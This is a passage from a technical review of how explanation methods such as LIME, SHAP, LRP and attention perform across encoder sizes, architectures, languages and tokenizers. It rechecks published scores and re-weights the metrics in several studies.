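| Attention | 0.5796 | 0.5651 (0.5241) | 0.5489 (0.5637) | 0.5390 (0.5561) | 0.5241 (0.5442) |

Only 10 of the 30 published scores for IMDB and 5 of the 30 for tweets are correct. Some of the errors look like copying mistakes. The 0.2355 published for Grad-CAM under BERT-base is the correct score for BERT-large, and the 0.5241 published for attention under BERT-base is the correct score for DeBERTa. LIME's published 0.8611 for DeBERTa on IMDB is its correct score on tweets.

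Grad-CAM's published score of 0.6621 on TinyBERT has a different cause. Its consistency on TinyBERT is −0.9593, and entering this as +0.9593 gives exactly 0.6621. The paper prints the correct IMDB score, 0.1824, in the column for tweets. The published Grad-CAM scores for the other four encoders can't be reproduced with either sign.

It isn't clear which sign is right. A consistency of −0.96 would mean that Grad-CAM's explanations of two trained copies were most alike on the texts where the copies' attention differed most, which is hard to believe. The mix-up of distance and similarity mentioned earlier could have produced the negative sign. Grad-CAM comes last by a wide margin with the negative sign, but with a positive sign throughout, it would score 0.7380 on DeBERTa and come third, just behind SHAP.

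Some of the errors reverse the trend with model size. In the published table, gradient times input improves from 0.6626 on TinyBERT to 0.7062 on DeBERTa, but by the formula it falls to 0.5966. On tweets, the table shows LRP improving from 0.6779 to 0.7285, but by the formula it falls from 0.7746 to 0.6139.

LIME's combined score on IMDB stays between 0.8473 and 0.8873, and differs by only 0.005 between the smallest and largest encoders. Model size does affect the individual metrics, but the gains and losses nearly cancel out. From the smallest encoder to the largest, LIME's agreement rises by 0.091 and its consistency by 0.023, while its contrastivity falls by 0.130 and its robustness worsens slightly.

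### What happens with other weights

Mersha and colleagues note that users can give more weight to the metrics they care about. Here are the recomputed rankings on DeBERTa with IMDB under four sets of weights:

| Weights | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Equal | LIME 0.88, SHAP 0.74, gradient times input 0.60, LRP 0.55, attention 0.52, Grad-CAM 0.25 |
| No consistency, the other three equal | LIME 0.85, SHAP 0.66, Grad-CAM 0.66, gradient times input 0.47, LRP 0.41, attention 0.37 |
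| Contrastivity 0.7, the others 0.1 each | LRP 0.78, LIME 0.70, SHAP 0.62, gradient times input 0.48, Grad-CAM 0.32, attention 0.23 |
| Robustness and consistency 0.5 each | Attention 1.00, LIME 0.99, SHAP 0.88, gradient times input 0.84, LRP 0.54, Grad-CAM −0.01 |

LIME comes first or second every time, so its lead is fairly stable. LRP overtakes it only when contrastivity has a weight above 0.61 and the remaining weight is split equally. The other methods vary widely in rank. Attention goes from last to first, and Grad-CAM from last to nearly second.

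The weights also determine whether LIME gets better or worse with model size. From TinyBERT to DeBERTa, its combined score rises by 0.04 without contrastivity but falls by 0.08 when contrastivity has a weight of 0.7.

Equal weights don't give the metrics equal influence. On DeBERTa, five of the six methods have a consistency between 0.9775 and 0.9999, so consistency barely separates them, while agreement ranges from 0.0653 to 0.9685. More than half of LIME's lead over SHAP comes from agreement, and most of the rest comes from robustness, which depends on the size of each method's scores.

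### What the design leaves open

Apart from the two BERTs, the encoders differ in much more than size. XLM-R was trained on text in 100 languages. DeBERTa's attention mechanism handles a token's content and position separately, and the model was trained on far more English text than BERT. DeBERTa's higher scores could come from any of these differences, and comparing one model of each design can't show how much each difference contributed.

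The more serious gap is that the study doesn't measure faithfulness. Mersha and colleagues mention the test of removing the highest-scored words, but don't use it because of its limited scalability and its use on simpler models. These reasons are weak, since DeYoung and colleagues had already applied the test to BERT, and removing words one at a time takes far fewer passes through a model than running LIME with its default 5,000 copies. Because the combined score doesn't test whether the highlighted words affected the prediction, LIME's first place can't show that its explanations are accurate.

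The study also leaves out the accuracy of the fine-tuned models, because its subject is the explanations. But accuracy affects how well the explanations agree with annotators. If TinyBERT mislabels more reviews than DeBERTa, a faithful explanation of those mistakes will highlight words that no annotator would choose. Larger models aren't always more accurate, either. In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa to spot biased news sentences, with five random seeds per model. BERT-large had a slightly lower F1 score than BERT-base (0.812 against 0.829).

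Mersha and colleagues give no figure for how well their three annotators agreed, and they don't explain how they merged the three rankings into one. They also omit several settings that can change the results, including the number of altered copies for LIME and SHAP, the layer used for Grad-CAM, and how they combined word-piece scores into word scores. This last setting matters when comparing encoders because BERT, XLM-R and DeBERTa split words differently.

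The study reports no error bars, but the standard error of its agreement scores can be roughly bounded. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and average m, their standard deviation is at most √(m(1 − m)). With 100 texts, the standard error of LIME's agreement on IMDB is at most 0.033 for TinyBERT, 0.031 for BERT-large and 0.018 for DeBERTa. The gap of 0.091 between TinyBERT and DeBERTa is about two and a half times its largest possible standard error, so the choice of texts probably doesn't explain it. The gap of 0.013 between TinyBERT and BERT-large could easily be due to chance.

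This calculation leaves out the variation between training runs, which Bogaert and colleagues found can be large. The consistency test required at least two trained copies of every encoder, so Mersha and colleagues could have reported agreement for each copy, but they give one figure per encoder.

### The follow-up

The companion paper that Mersha and colleagues released in March 2025 uses the same encoders, datasets and metrics, but replaces gradient times input and Grad-CAM with Integrated Gradients. It reaches the same conclusions about the other four methods, but this is not a replication, because all 160 metric scores for LIME, SHAP, LRP and attention are identical to the earlier ones. These scores include two misprints, a robustness of 0.03662 among figures with four decimals and a consistency of 0.09324 that should be 0.9324. The 40 combined scores for these methods are also identical,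 including their errors.

Only the results for Integrated Gradients are new. On IMDB, its agreement rose from 0.0697 with TinyBERT to 0.3721 with DeBERTa, but its robustness worsened from 0.2108 to 0.4411 and its contrastivity fell from 0.7502 to 0.3899. Gradient times input had followed the same pattern. None of the ten published combined scores for Integrated Gradients matches the formula. On DeBERTa, the published score of 0.7438 puts it just ahead of SHAP, but the formula gives about 0.57, far behind SHAP. The correct scores fall from TinyBERT to DeBERTa on both datasets, while the published ones rise.

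### Independent tests

No other team appears to have repeated the experiment. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) has a similar design, using the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, DeBERTa-base, and four attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP. But it studies how rewriting texts to protect privacy affects explanations, and it doesn't use TinyBERT, XLM-R or the largest DeBERTa.

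LIME did worse in other recent work that tested parts of these results. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edited short film reviews and recorded how often the top-ranked word changed. For a BERT classifier, it changed in 74% of 180 cases with LIME and 59% with leave-one-out. But Mersha and colleagues report an average change below 0.01 for LIME on every encoder. Both results can be true, because a tiny change in two nearly equal scores can swap the top two words.

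The type of edit matters just as much. Zhang and colleagues tested leave-one-out on BERT and RoBERTa across three datasets and found that the top word changed in 83% of cases after word deletions, but in only about 3% after synonym replacements or machine translation into another language and back. The deletion figure may be too high, because the printed formula compares the positions of the top words, and deleting an earlier word shifts every position after it. Mersha and colleagues don't specify their edits, so their robustness scores could have been very different with another choice.

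LIME doesn't rank above Integrated Gradients in every study either. In the follow-up by Mersha and colleagues, LIME's agreement with annotators was at least twice that of Integrated Gradients on every encoder and both datasets. *LIME-LLM* (2026) introduces a version of LIME that replaces words with fluent alternatives, and compares it with older methods on SST-2. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the new method scored 0.681 and Integrated Gradients 0.665. The paper reports that the new method scored 34% higher than standard LIME, which implies a score of about 0.51 for standard LIME.

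The finding that attention agrees poorly with people is easier to confirm. Chen and colleagues measured how well attention from the classification token identified words that experts had marked as biased, again on a scale where 0.5 is chance. With ordinary fine-tuning, the average was between 0.47 and 0.55 for all four encoders. The decline with size did not reappear. The score rose from 0.523 for BERT-base to 0.554 for BERT-large, and fell from 0.492 for the smaller RoBERTa to 0.470 for the larger one. Both differences are small compared with the standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.28.

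## Do explanations improve when an encoder grows?

The models in the five-encoder study differed in design as well as size. Two earlier studies come closer to isolating the effect of size, though the trends they found are weaker than they first appear. A 2024 study tested LIME on four sizes of a single encoder. LIME's faithfulness scores rose slightly with size, but its overlap with human rationales, the words people mark as evidence for a label, stayed flat. A 2023 study compared 16 encoders using two different attribution methods and found that explanations mostly agreed less with people as the encoders grew.

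### LIME on four sizes of DeBERTaV3

In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) used ready-made DeBERTaV3 models that classify whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The MNLI and e-SNLI datasets consist of such pairs. The third dataset, CoS-E, has common-sense questions with five possible answers. The models were not trained on these questions, so the software rewrote each one as a sentence-pair problem.

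| Version | Parameters | Layers | Width | Accuracy, MNLI | Accuracy, e-SNLI | Accuracy, CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xsmall | 22 million | 12 | 384 | 0.878 | 0.920 | 0.331 |
| small | 44 million | 6 | 768 | 0.878 | 0.922 | 0.336 |
| base | 86 million | 12 | 768 | 0.900 | 0.931 | 0.359 |
| large | 304 million | 24 | 1024 | 0.902 | 0.932 | 0.378 |

These parameter counts match the first two terms of the size formula, so they leave out the embedding table.

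For each model, Heyen and colleagues ran LIME on 100 texts per dataset and explained the label the model had chosen, right or wrong. To measure comprehensiveness, they removed the top 10%, 30% and 50% of tokens and averaged the three drops in probability. (The printed formula shows a sum, but the text describes an average, and some scores are just below 1, the maximum for an average.) To measure plausibility, they took as many top-scored words as people had marked on average, then divided the number of words the two sets shared by the number of distinct words across both. They could not measure plausibility on MNLI, which has no human markings.

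| Version | Comprehensiveness, MNLI | Comprehensiveness, e-SNLI | Comprehensiveness, CoS-E | Overlap with people, e-SNLI | Overlap with people, CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xsmall | 0.785 | 0.726 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.233 |
| small | 0.817 | 0.724 | 0.316 | 0.259 | 0.231 |
| base | 0.796 | 0.764 | 0.356 | 0.254 | 0.235 |
| large | 0.823 | 0.778 | 0.391 | 0.256 | 0.230 |

The largest model has the highest comprehensiveness on every dataset. If we use the paper's standard errors and treat the samples as independent, the gap between the smallest and largest models is about 1.1 standard errors on MNLI, 1.6 on e-SNLI and 3.1 on CoS-E. But only the CoS-E gap is clearly too large to be explained by the choice of texts.

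This calculation may be too strict, because the models explained the same texts. A text that scores low on one model probably tends to score low on the others, which would make the difference between models more certain than one would calculate from the separate errors. However, the standard errors leave out variation between training runs. The results on all three datasets come from the same four copies, one of each model, so a quirk of one copy could affect all three.

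Even the rise on CoS-E may not mean that LIME became more accurate. The scores are not normalised, so they could also have risen because the larger model was more confident in its answers.

The small and base versions have the same width but 6 and 12 layers respectively, so comparing them is a rare test of depth. Doubling the layers changed comprehensiveness by −0.021 on MNLI and by +0.040 on each of the other two datasets. None of these changes exceeded 1.5 standard errors. Overlap with human explanations changed by 0.005 or less.

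### The problem with neutral pairs

Heyen and colleagues suspect that comprehensiveness works poorly for neutral pairs. In one of their contradictory pairs, an adult holds a stick in the first sentence and walks away "empty-handed" in the second, so removing "empty-handed" removes the contradiction. A neutral pair may have no such word. In one neutral example, the first sentence describes boats close to fashionable restaurants, and the second says that bars and restaurants are interesting places. The pair is still neutral without "boats", so the model can keep answering "neutral" even if it relied heavily on that word.

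The scores by label, from the smallest model to the largest, give this argument some support:

| Label | Comprehensiveness, MNLI | Comprehensiveness, e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.810 → 0.939 | 0.805 → 0.759 |
| Entailment | 0.759 → 0.750 | 0.713 → 0.809 |
| Neutral | 0.788 → 0.789 | 0.663 → 0.768 |

Neutral pairs usually score lower than contradictions, but by less than the argument implies. Their scores were between 0.65 and 0.79 across the four models, so removing the top words usually changed the answer. If models simply answered "neutral" when evidence was missing, these scores would be close to zero. One likely reason the answer changes is that a deletion can make the second sentence trivially true. Without "interesting", the sentence means only that bars and restaurants are places.

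The results for each label also cast doubt on the trend with size. On MNLI, the whole rise comes from contradictions, where the gap is about three standard errors. On e-SNLI, the rise comes from the other two labels, and explanations of contradictions got slightly worse. If LIME really explained contradictions better in larger models, the improvement should appear on both datasets, since the task is the same. Each label has only about 33 pairs per dataset, so noise could easily explain this pattern.

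### Does flat overlap mean that LIME is wrong?

Heyen and colleagues expected larger models, which are more accurate, to agree more with people. When overlap stayed flat, they inferred some misalignment between LIME's explanations and how the models reach their answers. They acknowledged that this seemed to contradict the rise in comprehensiveness.

The inference only works if more accurate encoders rely more on the words that people would mark, and they may not. If an encoder gets more answers right by using words that people overlook, an accurate explanation would highlight those words, so overlap with the words people marked could stay flat or fall.

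There was also little reason for overlap to rise in this experiment. People had marked words that supported the right answer, while LIME explained the answer the model chose. Accuracy on e-SNLI improved by only 1.2 percentage points, and even the largest model got 62% of the CoS-E questions wrong.

If people and a random procedure each pick a share q of the words, their expected overlap is roughly q/(2 − q). People marked 19% of the words in e-SNLI and 26% in CoS-E, so the overlap expected by chance is about 0.10 and 0.15, respectively. LIME's overlap of 0.25 to 0.28 on e-SNLI is well above chance, but its 0.23 on CoS-E is not far above it.

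More recent evidence also suggests that plausibility is a poor guide to faithfulness. Basu and Chakraborty compared the two on e-SNLI for three text generators and found no correlation (within 0.04 of zero for every model). If the same is true of encoders, flat overlap is almost no evidence of whether LIME became more or less accurate.

The planted-shortcut test would give a clearer answer. Researchers could train all four sizes of DeBERTaV3 to rely on a known token and check how often LIME finds it.

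### Sixteen encoders and six groups of annotators

*Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) examined whose reasons a model's explanations resemble. The researchers recruited Black, Latino and White crowd workers in the United States and split each group into people under 36 and people over 37. After exclusions, 744 people supplied 7,458 annotations. Each annotator chose a label and then marked the words that supported it.

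The texts came from SST-2 film reviews, DynaSent reviews of products and services, and CoS-E. Jakobsen and colleagues compared explanations only on texts where all six groups chose the same label, which left 152 to 209 texts per dataset.

The study fine-tuned 16 encoders, including four sizes of ALBERT and the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3, and explained their predictions with attention rollout and Ali and colleagues' version of LRP. For each text, it selected the top-scored words, about 30% to match the share that people marked, and used token F1 to measure their agreement with the words people marked. The table shows the rank correlation between this agreement and parameter count.

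| Dataset | Attention rollout | LRP |
|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| SST-2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| CoS-E | −0.4 | +0.5 |

Jakobsen and colleagues expected larger models to agree more with people, but four of the six correlations are negative, and the paper reports all of them except LRP on SST-2 as statistically significant.

That significance is doubtful. The paper calculated each correlation from the scores of all six groups combined, which gives 16 × 6 = 96 data points. But the six scores for one encoder all come from the same explanations of the same texts, so they are far from independent. With 16 independent points, a rank correlation would need to be about 0.5 or stronger, in either direction, to be significant at the usual 5% level. By that standard, only LRP on CoS-E comes close, and there agreement *rose* with size. (Averaging the six groups first would remove some noise and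 might strengthen the correlations, but encoders from the same family aren't fully independent either.)

Parameter count is also an imperfect guide to depth here, since ALBERT-large is one of the smallest models but has 24 layers, as many as each of the four largest. Rollout loses detail with depth, so its falling agreement could come from the method rather than the models.

### Comparisons within families

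Comparing models within one family avoids most differences in design. The paper prints scores for only one such pair, two versions of MiniLM with the same width, one with 6 layers and the other with 12. With LRP, token F1 was 0.31 for the 6-layer version and 0.27 for the 12-layer version. The proportion of texts where at least half of the words marked by either the explanation or people were marked by both also fell, from 0.28 to 0.21. The deeper model's explanations agreed less with people's, but this is one pair of models with one training run each.

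Both MiniLMs are distilled models, meaning that their developers trained them to imitate a larger one. Jakobsen and colleagues report that distilled models agreed more with people overall:

| Model | Token F1, LRP | Share of texts with at least half overlap |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, 6 layers | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| MiniLM, 12 layers | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| DistilBERT | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 0.36 | 0.36 |
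| Average of all 16 encoders | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Only two of the four distilled models beat the average, and most of the advantage comes from DistilRoBERTa. Three of the four have just six layers, so the comparison can't separate the effects of distillation and depth.

LRP's average token F1 of 0.29 across encoders is low, about what randomly chosen words would score. If people mark 30% of the words and a method picks 30% at random, precision, recall and token F1 are all about 0.3. This doesn't mean that the explanations were random, because at least half of the words overlapped on 24% of texts, which random picks would rarely achieve. LRP must therefore have done worse than random on many other texts. But with an average this close to chance, a small decline with encoder size is hard to interpret.

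### People disagree about reasons too

The groups of annotators also disagreed, even though they had chosen the same labels. Token F1 between two groups ranged from about 0.60 to 0.67 on DynaSent, 0.52 to 0.64 on SST-2, and 0.41 to 0.52 on CoS-E. An explanation that matched one group perfectly would therefore score much lower against another.

Some of this disagreement probably reflects individual differences, because each group contributed only one annotation per text. CoS-E is also more open to interpretation. Jakobsen and colleagues give the example of a question about where people stand in a line outside, with "bus depot" as the answer. One person might mark "people standing" as the reason, and another "a line outside".

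On the two sentiment datasets, the models' explanations generally matched older annotators better than younger ones, except among White annotators on SST-2. Larger encoders did not narrow the differences between groups.

The choice of annotators can matter as much as the choice of model. For an average encoder, the group with the highest LRP agreement scored 0.054 above the group with the lowest, while the gap between the 6-layer and 12-layer MiniLMs was 0.04. A study that used different annotators for its small and large models could find an effect of model size that was due entirely to the annotators.

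### A newer comparison of base and large models

In their 2026 media-bias study of BERT and RoBERTa, Chen and colleagues tested plain attention, rollout, and a method that multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. The scores again measure agreement with experts, and 0.5 is chance.

| Family and training | Rollout, base → large | Gradient times attention, base → large |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.497 → 0.515 | 0.583 → 0.621 |
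| BERT, trained to attend to marked words | 0.506 → 0.496 | 0.566 → 0.535 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.426 → 0.484 | 0.687 → 0.620 |
| RoBERTa, trained to attend to marked words | 0.465 → 0.522 | 0.674 → 0.661 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, rollout scored higher on the larger model in both families, the opposite of the trend Jakobsen and colleagues found, but most of these scores are close to chance. The effect of size on gradient times attention depended on both the model family and the fine-tuning method. With ordinary fine-tuning, its scores improved with size on BERT and got worse on RoBERTa. When Chen and colleagues also trained the models to put attention on the experts' words, its scores got worse with size on BERT too.

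Chen and colleagues also looked for small sets of attention heads that could account for a model's predictions. They masked the biased words, restored the original outputs of up to 30 heads, and measured how much of the model's ability to separate biased from unbiased sentences returned. RoBERTa-large's predictions remained hard to account for in this way. However, 30 heads are 21% of the 144 in a base model but only 8% of the 384 in a large one, so the test is harder for the larger model. The test also explains predictions in terms of heads, and a prediction that depends on many heads could still depend on a single word.

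### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement with the five-encoder study disappears when we compare the same methods. Mersha and colleagues found that agreement with people rose for LIME but fell for LRP and attention. Jakobsen and colleagues used LRP and an attention-based method, and agreement mostly fell in their sentiment results too. Neither study shows that the explanations became less faithful.

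The main conflict is over LIME, whose agreement with people rose from 0.88 to 0.97 in Mersha and colleagues' five-encoder study but stayed flat in Heyen and colleagues' experiment. The difference in metrics could explain part of this. Suppose LIME picks the same three words on a small encoder and a large one, but puts them in the annotators' order only on the large one. Mersha and colleagues' score would rise sharply because it requires exact ranks, while Heyen and colleagues' overlap score would not change because it ignores order.

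The tasks differ too. A film review often contains a word such as "superb" that both people and models can use, whereas a sentence pair depends on how words in the two sentences relate. In Jakobsen and colleagues' study, the correlation between size and LRP's agreement was −0.3 on DynaSent and +0.5 on CoS-E, with the same 16 base models, method and metric. But the annotators' instructions also differed. People marked evidence for their label in the sentiment texts, while for CoS-E they marked any word whose removal would make them less confident. The second instruction resembles a removal test and may lead people to choose different words.

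The annotators and models also differed. Mersha and colleagues used three machine-learning experts, while many crowd workers annotated e-SNLI and CoS-E. Heyen and colleagues tested only one model family, whereas most of LIME's gain in the five-encoder study came with XLM-R large and DeBERTa, which differ from the BERTs in more than size. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so it isn't known how much each contributed.

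### Larger text generators

Research on text generators covers a much wider range of sizes. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) removed parts of yes-or-no questions and compared how eleven generators responded. Across pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for the predictions, 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences and 0.17 for the effects of removing single words. Models can therefore give similar answers while relying on different words, which is another reason not to expect accuracy and human agreement to rise together. However, the gap between predictions and sentence effects partly reflects agreement on which answer was right. When both models answered correctly, the sentence effects agreed better than the predictions did.

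In other studies, generators explain their own answers in words. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, inserted random words into questions for 75 models and checked whether the explanations mentioned the words that had changed the answer. Within each family, larger models did better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also reports that faithfulness rose by 11.9 percentage points with each doubling in size, but *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found no clear trend among commercial models. These results don't carry over to encoder classifiers, which can't write explanations. A larger generator may explain itself better because it is better at following instructions and describing its reasons, whereas LIME and LRP apply the same fixed procedure to every encoder, regardless of its capability.

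## How much depends on architecture, language and task?

Encoders of different sizes often also differ in vocabulary, training data and how they represent word order. Each of these differences can change explanation scores, sometimes more than depth or width does.

### Multilingual encoders

The most useful evidence comes from *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024), which compares two multilingual encoders, mBERT and XLM-R base, with monolingual BERT and RoBERTa models for English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. The study used three classification tasks per language and five attribution methods: last-layer attention, attention times its gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT.

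They measured faithfulness with the zero-input versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency described earlier. They divided each result by the result for random scores, so 1 is chance level and higher is better for both. The highest possible result still depends on the model, unlike with normalised AOPC. For example, a perfect explanation scores at most 1/0.8 = 1.25 on sufficiency if random words preserve 80% of a prediction, and at most 2 if they preserve 50%.

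Zhao and Aletras conclude that larger multilingual models get less faithful explanations relative to monolingual ones. These are the average gaps, where a negative number means that the multilingual model did worse:

| Multilingual model | Compared with | Parameters | Sufficiency gap | Comprehensiveness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | BERT | 167 million | +0.07 | +0.10 |
| XLM-R base | RoBERTa | 278 million | −0.10 | −0.23 |
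| XLM-R large | RoBERTa | 550 million | −0.19 | −0.20 |

The first two rows provide little evidence about the effect of depth or width, because mBERT and XLM-R base both have 12 layers of width 768, the same as BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. XLM-R base has 153 million more parameters than the English RoBERTa-base, all from its larger vocabulary, which has about 200,000 more entries with 768 parameters each.

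Comparing XLM-R base with XLM-R large is a better test, because the two share a vocabulary and training data. The large model has twice as many layers, and they are wider. Its sufficiency gap was bigger in all five languages, but its comprehensiveness gap was slightly smaller. That small improvement comes from one extreme result for Integrated Gradients on an English reading task, where comprehensiveness was 1.04 on the base model and 3.28 on the large one. Without that increase, the average gap would be −0.23 for both models.

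Zhao and Aletras also compared BERT-base with BERT-large on the three English tasks:

| Method | Sufficiency, base → large | Comprehensiveness, base → large |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.279 → 1.045 | 1.699 → 1.564 |
| Attention times gradient | 1.272 → 1.037 | 1.717 → 1.581 |
| Gradient times input | 1.005 → 1.005 | 1.233 → 1.134 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.127 → 1.158 | 1.694 → 1.731 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.044 → 1.025 | 1.281 → 1.053 |

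Most scores fell, whereas LIME's comprehensiveness had risen slightly with size on DeBERTaV3. The paper suggests that larger models are harder to explain because they are more complex. But the average fall in sufficiency comes entirely from the two attention methods, and Integrated Gradients improved a little. The cause could equally be that last-layer attention works worse in a deeper encoder. The paper also evaluates explanations for only one trained copy of each model, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

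### How finely the tokenizer splits words

A multilingual vocabulary covers many languages, so it often splits words that a monolingual one keeps whole. Spanish BERT has a single token for "desagradable" ("unpleasant"), while mBERT splits it into "desa", "grada" and "ble". On the English tasks, XLM-R split 26% of words and RoBERTa 8%.

Splitting words into pieces could lower a faithfulness score even if the encoder uses the same words. If a method gives "desa" a high score and the test masks only that piece, the encoder may still recognise the word from the other two pieces.

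Zhao and Aletras found a strong negative correlation between extra splitting and the faithfulness gap, −0.86 for sufficiency and −0.91 for comprehensiveness. Both figures rest on only six points: English, Spanish and French for each of two model families. All three XLM-R points have more extra splitting and worse gaps than the three mBERT points, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between the families. (The values for XLM-R also come from the large model, which mixes in the effect of size.)

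Hindi, which was left out of the correlation, doesn't fit the pattern that models splitting fewer words have more faithful explanations. XLM-R splits only 33% of Hindi words and the Hindi RoBERTa splits 87%, but their average scores were almost the same.

Their experiment with a replacement tokenizer is stronger evidence. They gave XLM-R base the tokenizer of the French RoBERTa and built vectors for the new tokens from those of tokens that both vocabularies contained. The layers kept their pre-trained weights, and the model then went through fine-tuning as usual. Averaged over the five methods and three French tasks, the results were:

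| Model | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R base | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| XLM-R base with the French tokenizer | 1.19 | 1.37 |
| French RoBERTa | 1.24 | 1.51 |

The new tokenizer closed about 70% of the gap on both measures, without any change in the model's depth or width. The effect may be smaller in other languages, because the researchers chose French for having the largest gap. Some of the improvement could also have come from the new token vectors rather than from how the words were split.

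How much the tokenizer splits text is unlikely to explain differences between languages by itself. Basu and Chakraborty found that gradient scores for GPT-2 beat random words 66% of the time in Hindi, where the tokenizer expands the text 8.1 times, but only 16% of the time in French, where it expands the text 1.8 times. The Hindi and French datasets also had different content, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language.

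The gaps between multilingual and monolingual models nearly vanished when Zhao and Aletras used partial masking, their test that erases part of each word's embedding. They suggest that this test is less sensitive to tokenization because it uses the scores of all the tokens. But partial masking may be bad at detecting differences. For BERT on short film reviews, all five methods had a comprehensiveness between 1.1995 and 1.2007 on this test. If it can't distinguish attention from Integrated Gradients, similar scores for two encoders are only weak evidence that the encoders don't differ.

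### The same tasks in two languages

The Spanish and French experiments used the same three types of task, which makes it possible to compare the effects of language and task. These are the comprehensiveness scores, averaged over the five methods:

| Task | mBERT, Spanish | mBERT, French | XLM-R base, Spanish | XLM-R base, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 1.64 | 1.77 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
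| Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Explanation quality was almost the same in Spanish and French, except for a modest difference on sentiment with mBERT. The task mattered much more for mBERT. Its explanations were far better than random on sentiment but no better than random on sentence pairs, perhaps partly because neutral pairs may contain no decisive word. XLM-R's explanations were best on paraphrases.

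Spanish and French are closely related, so the effect of language could be larger for a more distant pair. The two encoders have the same depth and width, so the gap between them on sentiment must come from something else, such as their vocabularies or pre-training.

### BERT and ModernBERT on meaningless text

Some attribution methods favour certain positions or tokens regardless of what the text means. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) looked for such biases in BERT-base and the newer ModernBERT-base. They created texts of 20 tokens with random labels, so no word or position could help a classifier predict the label. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another had only full stops and commas, and another had a different punctuation mark at each position. As expected, the classifiers did no better than chance.

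They fine-tuned ten copies of each encoder and recorded which token each of six methods ranked first. Without any bias, each position should come first in 5% of texts. To compare two distributions, they used the Jensen–Shannon distance:

JS(P, Q) = √[½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)], with M = (P + Q)/2.

KL is the divergence introduced earlier for contrastivity. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If a method ranks a full stop first in 70% of texts and a comma first in 30%, its distance from an even split is 0.17. A method that always chose the first of 20 positions would have a distance of 0.92 from an even spread across all 20.

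The paper uses this distance in three metrics:

- Bias-cons is the average distance between copies of a model trained from different seeds.
- Bias-agg is the distance between the pooled results of all ten copies and an even spread.
- Bias-attr is a method's average distance from the other methods on the same model.

Here is Bias-agg, averaged over the six methods:

| Text | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token, BERT | Token, ModernBERT |
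|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the" and full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

ModernBERT's explanations had less position bias than BERT's on two datasets but more token bias on all three. The difference could be large for a single method. On the punctuation marks, the plain gradient's position bias fell from 0.44 with BERT to 0.05 with ModernBERT, while its token bias rose from 0.34 to 0.56.

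One possible reason for the lower position bias is that BERT adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, while ModernBERT represents relative positions inside its attention layers. But ModernBERT also has 22 layers instead of 12, 149 million parameters instead of 110 million, and different pre-training data. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

The pooled results can also hide preferences that vary between copies. One copy might favour the start of the text and another the end, and pooling would partly cancel these preferences. Bias-cons for position averaged 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT.

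A preference isn't always caused by the method, since a classifier trained on random labels may learn one by accident. If the classifier does react most to the first token, a faithful method should rank that token first. Bias-attr helps separate the two cases because it compares methods on the same models. The plain gradient had the highest Bias-attr for position in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. In all six, the method with the highest position Bias-attr also had the highest position Bias-agg, so Kamp and colleagues suggest that the methods that differ most from the others may be the least reliable. Some of that link is automatic, though, because when the other methods are close to an even spread, a method far from them is also far from an even spread.

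The biases were generally smaller in a task that the classifiers could learn. Kamp and colleagues built texts from three sentences that either all made causal claims or all made none, and used all six orders of each set, so the most influential sentence should appear equally often at the beginning, middle and end. Both encoders had F1 scores above 0.98. BERT's explanations leaned slightly towards the last sentence, especially in texts without causal claims. On causal texts, ModernBERT's Bias-agg ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for a version of SHAP. The large biases in the random-label experiments may therefore be poor evidence about accurate classifiers, although position in a three-sentence text is also a coarser measure.

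### Do method rankings carry over?

Even if scores aren't comparable between encoders, the same method might still come out best on each. *Contrast-CAT* tests this on DistilBERT, BERT-base and RoBERTa. It introduces a method that compares each token's vector with one from a reference text to which the model gives almost no probability of the class in question. A token's score is

Σ_ℓ α_iℓ × Σ_j (∂f/∂A_iℓ)_j × (A_iℓ − R_iℓ)_j,

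where A_iℓ is the vector of token i in layer ℓ, R_iℓ is the reference vector, and α_iℓ is the average attention to the token. Subtracting the reference is meant to remove information unrelated to the class. The method repeats this with 30 references and averages the best resulting explanations.

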